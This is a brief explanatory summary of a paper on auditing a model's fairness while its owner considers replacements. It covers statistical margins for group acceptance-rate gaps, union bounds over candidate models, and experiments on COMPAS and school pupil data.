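An audit can take months, and the model's owner may want to replace the model in the meantime. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, the auditor sees the current model's decisions on a sample and knows which replacements the owner is considering. The auditor must find one or all of the replacements that have the same gap in acceptance rates between two groups as the current model. Because the auditor chooses after seeing the data, the estimated gap must be accurate for every possible replacement at once.

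For a finite list of candidate replacement models, the paper proves this with a union bound, and each group again needs its own minimum count. If the sample includes 30 people from the smaller group, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin on the gap of at least ±0.25 for one fixed model at 95% confidence, no matter how many people the auditor samples from the larger group. With 1,000 candidates, the margin is at least ±0.42.

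The experiments replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled people, the error in the estimated gap was about 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on school pupil data. Each experiment compared only two broad groups, such as male and female pupils, so the results do not show that the method works for small intersectional groups. An auditor who expects the model to be updated should set the minimum count in advance and, where possible, recruit directly from any group that falls short.
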